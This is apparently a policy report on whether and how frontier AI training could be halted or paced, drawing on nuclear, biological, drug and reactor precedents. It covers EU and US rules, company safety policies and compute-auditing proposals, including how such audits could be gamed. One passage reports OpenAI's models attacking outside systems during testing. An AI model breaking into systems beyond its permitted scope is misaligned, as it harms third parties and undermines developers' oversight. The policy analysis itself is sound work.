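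The first half of that argument is fairly strong. Nuclear inspectors look for a few kilograms of a material that has almost no everyday use and is very hard to replace. But the fermenters and freeze-dryers in a germ weapons factory can also make vaccines, antibiotics and yeast. Because bacteria multiply, a government can destroy its cultures before an inspection and regrow them from a vial afterwards, so a significant quantity or a material balance would be of little use to inspectors.

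Iraq, however, offers some evidence that inspectors can find useful things to count in biology. United Nations inspectors working there after 1991 suspected a biological weapons programme, which Iraq denied, saying that its factory at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors found no weapon, but they did find that Iraq had imported many tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for a large part of it. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced germs for weapons, and in August, after a senior official defected, that it had loaded them into munitions. But the inspectors needed four years even with powers imposed on a defeated country, and no government is likely to accept such terms voluntarily.

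The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more realistic model. Its inspectors have visited ordinary chemical plants since 1997, and the industry has come to accept them. Supporters of a biological inspectorate argue that even imperfect visits would make a programme as large as the Soviet one much harder to disguise. They are probably right about a network of factories, but a few people working in a legitimate vaccine laboratory would be harder to detect.

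The convention still has no verification system. In December 2022 its members set up a working group on compliance, verification and other subjects, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. It ended 2025 without agreeing on a set of measures. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software might help sort through trade records and scientific papers, but it cannot give inspectors access to a closed laboratory. The next review conference, where members could adopt stronger measures, is due by the end of 2027.

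### Information that is secret from the start

The United States also tried to control the knowledge behind nuclear weapons. Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, or the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. The government interprets the law as applying even to a private citizen who works out a design at home from public sources.

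The government tested that reading in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of weapons factories. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. In March the government persuaded a federal judge, Robert Warren, to forbid publication. American courts almost never block publication in advance, because the Constitution protects the press. Warren recognized that a mistaken ban would harm free speech, but he reasoned that allowing publication by mistake might contribute to nuclear war.

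The magazine's defenders argued that Morland had used no secret documents and that any government able to build a hydrogen bomb could repeat his research. Officials had mistakenly put a report with sensitive details of weapon design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where a researcher for the defence found it during the case. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

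The ban on publication had lasted about six months. No higher court ruled on it, so it remains unsettled whether the government can suppress what private people work out for themselves. People with security clearances can still lose their jobs or go to prison for disclosing Restricted Data. Secrecy about engineering details may well have slowed some weapons programmes, but it offers little protection once someone without a clearance has printed the idea. Morland's readers could not build a hydrogen bomb because they still had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

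## Where AI rules and company promises apply

Neither the European Union nor any American state requires a company to get permission before it trains a frontier model. The main AI laws apply when a company offers a model to customers, although some of their duties begin earlier. Most clauses that could stop a training run are in companies' own policies and in proposals that Congress has not passed.

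| Rule | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission | Largely exempt | Duties to evaluate and reduce risk; the Commission can restrict or recall |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Continues only if the company accepts the risk | Same | Same, with a report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | No approval needed | Published framework and regular summaries of risk | Published report |
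| OpenAI's policy | Halt at the "Critical" level | Safeguards against a misaligned model at "High" | Safeguards against misuse at "High" |
| Google's policy | Security for the model's weights | Safety review of some models | Safety review |
| Anthropic's policy | Delay in limited circumstances | Published risk reports | Published risk reports |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates AI once it reaches the market. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, though this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Another clause excludes models built solely for scientific research.

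Providers of general-purpose models have the heaviest duties when a model has "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. They must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining providers on 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it has no matching power to stop a training run.

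The Act does affect training in one respect, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the notice may be due long before release.

Internal use is harder to classify. The Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, exempt a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that a company did not release but used for AI research might qualify.

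The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Signatories promise to proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. By the time of release, they must normally give the AI Office, part of the Commission, a report on the model's capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. They must usually also let independent evaluators test the model.

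The code therefore contains a promise to stop development, but no point at which a company must wait for outside approval. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether a model meets them. The AI Office can question the report afterwards.

### California and New York

California came close to adopting a research-stage control in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a developer to take precautions "before beginning to initially train" a very large model, including making sure it could shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

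Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies on disclosure. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it.

Unlike the EU's Act, SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks.

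The state cannot order a halt under SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

SB 53 gives some legal force to company promises, because the attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own framework. A company whose framework promised to halt development at some level of danger could be fined for continuing. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework covered by the law also may not be the company's best-known safety policy. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California that is separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

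New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban would have applied only to deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

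### Company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the plainest wording on development. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The leaders can relax the requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, but OpenAI promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to remain more protective than the rival.

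Before Google deploys a model externally, one of its own governance bodies must judge adequate a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In September 2025 Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained the strongest promise, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and keeps a narrower promise to delay a dangerous model while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead over competitors. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions.

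The competition that led Anthropic to drop the commitment is a real problem for any developer acting alone. But the narrower promise depends on the company's own view of its lead, and it stops applying when the race is close, which is when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

### From blocking releases to blocking training

In June 2026, four months after that change, Anthropic asked the US government for a market-stage control. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testing had shown to be unacceptably dangerous. Amodei compared frontier models with aircraft and drugs. He thought the most powerful systems might one day look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules, but that it was too early to write them.

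Anthropic's more detailed plan, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. It names four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

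By September Amodei had changed his mind about the pace of development, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's models had attacked outside systems during testing. He called for evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company. He also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

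The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed rules closer to a reactor permit. It outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under a defined administrative process, the government could block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.

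Under the speed limit, a company would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The waiting period would be easier to check than the power to block, but someone would still have to judge whether a model is significantly better than the last one and which work counts as improving its successors. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips run calculations more efficiently, and he does not want to ban that. A model that both writes data filters and designs training methods would be hard to supervise under such a rule.

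OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different limit on training, based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models score lower. Developers would agree not to go below a common score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect progress made after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls the idea good but weaker than the alternatives, partly because developers could game the measure.

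### Congress and the White House

The main Senate talks in 2026 were about the release of AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators' draft would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests, and by mid-September they had not published a text. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

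The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could replace California's rules on internal use with federal powers that apply only from release. Anthropic opposed that kind of replacement in June unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed.

The Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, ruled out committee action before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the short session between the election and the new Congress in January.

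Other bills have fared no better. Opponents blocked one that would have required access to models 45 days before their release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have pushed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Democrats have offered further plans, including a framework for catastrophic risks, proposed by the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that control in Washington was about to shift after the election and that calls for restrictions were growing.

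On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

The accord covers training as well as deployment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

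- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

None of these layers gives an outsider the power to stop a training run or a release, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord's text says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

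### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic announced several steps of its own with the November essay, and they apply at different stages. It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

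Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that these staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

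Anthropic adopted a version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Under this wording, the company can still use the model for safety research straight away.

All these steps are voluntary. Anthropic set the conditions, will judge whether it has met them, and can end any of the delays at any time. Its embedded evaluators may make a false report harder. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

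### How much time a wait would buy

A waiting period slows research without stopping it, because the company can keep using its previous model. If each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before, during a 60-day wait the company does the research it could have done in 48 days with the new model, so it loses 12 days. Over five generations it would lose 60 days. The loss is larger when new models speed up research more.

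The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the delays with a much more elaborate model of AI progress. The table gives its median results from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | Begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement |
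| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | Stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. By this estimate, the experimental 14-day rule would matter more than the more widely reported six-week delay, if Anthropic kept the rule.

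Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model with superintelligence as the end point. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Their results agree with Lifland's but do not independently support them, because both rest on the same assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from very wide ranges.

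Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. The estimated four months is still well short of that, and the agency he proposes would have to lengthen the wait considerably to make up the difference. He calls even six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay of six weeks can set one company back significantly against its competitors while barely changing when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous capability.

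### Critics who want a full pause

Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The AI Futures Project disagrees with him mainly about whether companies can build it safely. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

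Lifland supports the proposed power to block training and internal deployment, but expects disputes over every decision because the science of assessing risk is so poor. The group also prefers limits on the compute used for AI research over rules that depend on proving a model safe.

American limits might slow China too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. This weakens the objection that an American slowdown would hand China the lead, but does not remove it, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

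Olle Häggström, who has long written about AI risk, thinks AI development has to stop, not just slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but revised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

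The analogy is persuasive only if the drop is close and nobody can see it coming. Amodei's case for pacing assumes that researchers can learn where the danger lies by studying today's models, which would make time spent moving slowly useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful operation solves most of the problems with current systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that it will be enough for much more powerful ones. That criticism is fair. Neither side can yet show how well current safety methods will work on a superintelligent model, so much of the dispute is about which mistake would be worse.

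### Critics who see regulatory capture

Other opponents think Anthropic is seeking rules that suit it. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry or firm shapes regulation for its own benefit. Outside tests, embedded evaluators and strict security are expensive, and a company with billions in revenue can afford them more easily than a newcomer. A firm that helps write the rules can also make its existing practices the legal standard, so its competitors have to adapt.

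Parts of the proposals fit this account poorly. The June thresholds would exempt small developers, although a growing rival would face the full costs just as it became a serious competitor. The waiting period would most burden the company with the best model, since developers behind the frontier would have nothing new to hold back. Amodei also opposes weakening the liability rules that let people sue AI companies, and says that complying with a new law should not protect a company from such suits, a protection that an incumbent seeking to protect its position would usually want.

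The suspicion is still reasonable, because a company's motives can be mixed and the details of a law often matter more than its stated aim. Congress could reduce the risk by having an independent agency choose the tests, the thresholds and the evaluators. The agency would need its own technical staff, because otherwise it would depend on the companies it regulates for its knowledge of the models.

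## What the precedents show about enforcing a halt on AI development

The six precedents give very different answers to the five questions about a halt.

| Precedent | What triggers the control | Who is bound | What the regulator can observe | Main exemptions | How halts ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Giving an unapproved drug to one person; selling it | Anyone who tests or sells in the United States | Filings, trial records, inspected sites | Laboratory and animal work; trials abroad | Sponsors usually corrected a specific fault |
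| Genetic engineering | Two types of experiment (1974); an application to sell (1998) | Scientists who agreed; companies selling in the EU | Published papers; applications | Most other experiments; all laboratory work | Agreement on containment; new labelling rules |
| Gain-of-function funding | The expected or actual result of an experiment | Organisations that take federal money | Grant applications and signed statements | Organisations without federal money; most purely computational work | A review process after three years; the 2025 suspensions outlasted their deadline |
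| Pathogen permits | Holding a listed agent | Everyone in the United States | Registered laboratories | Unlisted organisms | Texas A&M had to correct its violations and pass a new inspection |
| Reactor licensing | Starting construction; loading fuel | Anyone building a civilian reactor | Building sites and fuel | Test reactors under the Department of Energy | New safety requirements after Three Mile Island |
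| Weapons treaties | Making or acquiring a weapon | Member states | Declared nuclear material; almost nothing in biology | Five nuclear powers; peaceful work | Some governments cheated, shut out inspectors or left |

Six cases cannot prove a general rule, partly because the features that might explain compliance often occur together. When utilities obeyed the NRC after Three Mile Island, they needed both a licence and a fuel that inspectors could count, and nobody can say how much each contributed to their compliance. But one clear exception can show that a claim about halts does not always hold.

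### Counting a scarce input

A halt should be easier to enforce if the forbidden work needs something rare that inspectors can count. Reactor fuel and smallpox are good examples. Regulators have much less control over anthrax, because it occurs in nature and a thief can regrow it from a trace.

But counting material only helps a regulator discover a breach; it doesn't give the developer a reason to stop. Inspectors knew the size of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% quite precisely in June 2025, and they have not been able to check it since. In Iraq, they found nothing missing from the declared stocks while the government was building undeclared plants. Berg's 1974 halt held although there was no scarce material to count.

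Compute is the natural thing to count for AI, because advanced chips come from a few factories and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that compute suppliers may be able to notice a large training run even if the developer does not report it.

Chips have many more lawful uses than weapons material. Highly enriched uranium has almost no everyday use, so an inspector who finds some in an undeclared building has probably found a violation. The chips used to train a model can also be used to answer customers' questions, test safeguards or forecast the weather. An inspector who sees that a data centre is busy therefore still doesn't know whether its owner has broken a halt.

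The compute a developer needs to reach a given capability also falls over time. The IAEA can keep using 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium because the physics of a bomb does not change. In AI, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A limit on operations would have to fall just as quickly to keep covering the same capability, and it would then also cover smaller companies and universities, which are more numerous and harder to monitor. A halt enforced through compute is therefore likely to get harder to maintain the longer it lasts.

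### Checking what the chips are doing

Data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what computations they run, so recent research on verification concentrates on how developers use their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) described six largely independent methods that governments could combine. Some rely on security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies had not yet been built or seriously tested.

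*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a method that could begin with ordinary record-keeping. A company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or program responsible. It would sort the jobs into research that improves capabilities and everything else, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks), and have an outside auditor check them. Each report would also describe about 30 of the projects the company had classed as harmless, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

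Regulators could then cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In the proposal's invented example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share spent on customers from 19% to 51%. In a summary under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid advance driven by AI improving AI) by a year.

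Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. A percentage cap also allows more compute as the company grows. If the company tripled its stock of chips, 15% of the new total would equal 45% of the old one.

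The proposal lists the use of compute outside the company and the mislabelling of capabilities research among its most worrying loopholes. Gain-of-function policy has the same problem with mislabelling, because a project's category there also depends on what it might produce. In AI, an experiment that makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor might also make the model better at reasoning. The proposal counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. This makes the rule harder to evade, but a tight cap would also stop some safety work.

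In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likewise finds that limits on inputs are easy to measure but fairly easy to game. A regulator could instead set limits on the model itself, such as the perplexity limit that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore stop pretraining at the limit and continue training the model with reinforcement learning.

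Developers could also manipulate the score. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model could surely be very capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its score would understate its capability.

### Weights and pathogen stocks

After training, the main thing to guard is the file containing the model's weights. Weights resemble pathogens more than uranium because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Ordinary counting error can hide a theft of anthrax spores, and an inventory can't reveal a copied file at all because nothing is missing. But a company can record who opens the file and how much data leaves its network, while a laboratory has no similar way to track a vial carried out in someone's pocket.

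Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them, whereas stolen bacteria need only nutrients to grow. Controls on compute can therefore still limit what a thief does with a model, although running one copy takes far less compute than training it.

Carpenter and Ezell contrast models with failed drugs, which stay with the company and which few people would want to steal. They ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, for some later modifications, or for operating the data centres that store regulated models. Approval for data centres would work much like a pathogen permit, because the government would license the site and the people with access to it without having to predict what each project would produce.

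Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that someone could steal a company's training methods and misuse them even if the company never built a dangerous model. Training methods are ideas, and the *Progressive* case showed that secrecy law can do little once an idea is in print. If a halt stopped training but did nothing about security, people not bound by it could steal both the model weights and the methods.

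### The need for a later approval

Drug companies obey clinical holds largely because they will want the FDA's approval later. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company earns more from its newest products than from its older ones, so even a very profitable company wants to keep the regulator's good opinion. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says that technology companies treat fines as a routine business expense, and it calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage at which to regulate. The long European halt on crop approvals supports this view.

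The prospect of approval does not always make companies cautious, however. Richardson-Merrell needed the FDA's approval for thalidomide and used its trial supply to prepare the market while it waited. LILCO needed a licence to run Shoreham, and it got one after the NRC relaxed the rule blocking it. The incentive to be cautious also weakens once a company has approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

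For AI, the larger difficulty is that a company can profit from a model it never sells. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and would bring in $10 billion, all from customers. A developer that expected the regulator to refuse release would not train the model, because it would lose $2 billion. Now suppose $4 billion of the $10 billion comes instead from using the model inside the company to speed up research. The developer could train the model, accept the refusal and still gain $2 billion.

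A developer could use an unreleased model to help build a successor and submit only the successor for approval. A drug company could not easily use an illegal trial this way, because the FDA would want the patients' records. An AI regulator could ask which models had contributed to the new one, but it would need access to the developer's internal logs to check the answer.

Controls on release may encourage internal use. Westover argues that if regulators block only dangerous deployments, companies will have less reason to release their models or to test them on tasks where they might behave badly. People outside the companies would then know less about what the best models could do.

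A developer needs customers or investors to pay for its chips, so it probably cannot rely on internal use alone for many years. That gives a regulator of sales some influence over the long run. But the most worrying period may be a few months in which one company uses an unreleased model to pull ahead of its competitors, and the threat of refusing to approve a sale next year may not stop it.

### Disagreement over an "FDA for AI"

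In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, called for an "FDA-like" regime. Carpenter and Ezell examine what makes such a regime work for drugs. The table summarizes their comparison.

| What approval depends on | Drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
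| A definite thing to approve | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Identifiable firms | Sponsors that file with the regulator | A few large developers, but many possible modifiers |
| Tests that measure the risk | Long experience with harms such as liver damage | Tests that mostly look for dangers people have already imagined |
| Testing the regulator can see | Registered trials | Company tests, often poorly documented |
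| Development the regulator can see | Hard to hide from doctors, insurers and police | Perhaps visible through the use of compute |

Failure to imagine what could go wrong is the hardest problem to solve by adding inspectors. AI tests have been compared with the stress tests that banks went through before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A shortage of inspectors also matters. In 2022 American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, while frontier AI had no comparable workforce of inspectors.

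They do not conclude that approval is impossible, and some of their conditions have since become easier to meet. For example, METR has examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, which is much closer to the access a drug regulator expects. But defining the model has probably become harder, because companies keep changing their models after the main training run.

The AI Now Institute takes a more favourable view of the FDA, though it does not say whether AI needs a new agency. It emphasises what the public learned from drug regulation, which led companies to study how their products worked by requiring evidence before sale. A similar duty might make AI less opaque. The institute also wants developers to prove that a product is effective, so that regulators can weigh its benefits against its risks.

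Yet the paper says the FDA's approach fits best where an AI system has a particular use, such as reading medical scans, and questions whether anyone could list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. Its analysis is therefore more useful for regulating products than for deciding whether a training run should continue.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now Institute quotes, reject the idea, saying it would cause technological stagnation and endanger the American lead in computing. The fall in new drugs after 1962 gives them some support. AI Now also acknowledges that regulatory hurdles have hindered competition between drug companies, and that the fees these companies pay give them leverage over the agency. But supporters and critics of a halt measure success differently, because delay is an unwanted side effect when regulators review useful products, but it is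 the purpose of a halt on training.

Reactor licensing is the better example of when to require approval, because a reactor must be approved before it is built. Carpenter and Ezell also note how hard it is to build a reactor outside the regulated system. But reactor law is little help in deciding what evidence to require for approval. An engineer can calculate how much heat a core will produce after shutdown and test the pumps that remove it, while nobody can yet make a comparable calculation about whether a model will pursue its developers' aims.

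### What breaking a halt would have to cost

A company that cared only about money would break a halt when:

gain > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose that breaking the halt would bring a developer $1 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a developer certain to be fined for one violation would lose only a thousandth of its gain. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A penalty equal to that revenue would deter the company if the chance of detection were above about 6% ($1 billion divided by $17 billion).

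The result depends heavily on the assumed gain. The middle row applies the AI Act's maximum rate of 3% to annual revenue, estimated as four times the quarterly figure.

| Penalty | Detection needed if the gain is $1 billion | Detection needed if the gain is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| 3% of a year's revenue, about $2 billion | Above 49% | Cannot deter |
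| A quarter's sales, $17 billion | Above 6% | Above 59% |

These figures are illustrative. No American law or EU rule takes away a quarter's sales for an unauthorised training run. Revenue is not profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. A company that stopped serving customers would lose less than $17 billion, because it would save some of its costs. If the net loss were $5 billion, the chance of detection would have to be above 20% to deter a gain of $1 billion. The loss could also be larger, because customers might not come back.

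A regulator might hesitate to impose the larger penalty, since it would cut off hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong. If the company expected that hesitation, the threat would deter it much less. A regulator might also discover a violation too late. CDC learned of the infection at Texas A&M more than a year after it happened, and a developer could train several models in that time.

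The calculation treats a company as one person, but the people inside it face different risks. A chief executive who signs a false statement may be taken to court, and an engineer may tell a reporter or refuse to take part. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures in documents that carry legal liability, partly because directors would then check the figures to protect themselves.

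### Conditions on funding

Funding conditions seem, almost by definition, not to cover private actors, and gain-of-function policy has had that gap since 2014. But private laboratories generally followed NIH's rules on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and Martin Cline's loss of grants shows that such conditions can affect anyone who expects to need the funder again.

Frontier AI companies rely mostly on customers and investors for funding, so cutting off research grants would hurt university groups but barely affect the largest training runs. The government could refuse to buy from a company that broke a halt, but it is only one of many customers.

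Private organisations might apply their own conditions. AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence against bad drugs, because they can refuse to recommend or cover a product, and finds the equivalents for AI much less developed. A bank, for example, could require a borrower to comply with a halt as a condition of a data centre loan. It would have little reason to set that condition unless a breach threatened the borrower's ability to repay, which again requires a serious legal penalty.

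### Free-speech limits in the United States

American officials also have a constitutional reason to regulate through funding. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government exclude abortion counselling from a family planning programme it paid for. The government has much less freedom to restrict speech it doesn't fund, and the *Progressive* case left open whether even the danger of nuclear weapons justifies banning something before it is published.

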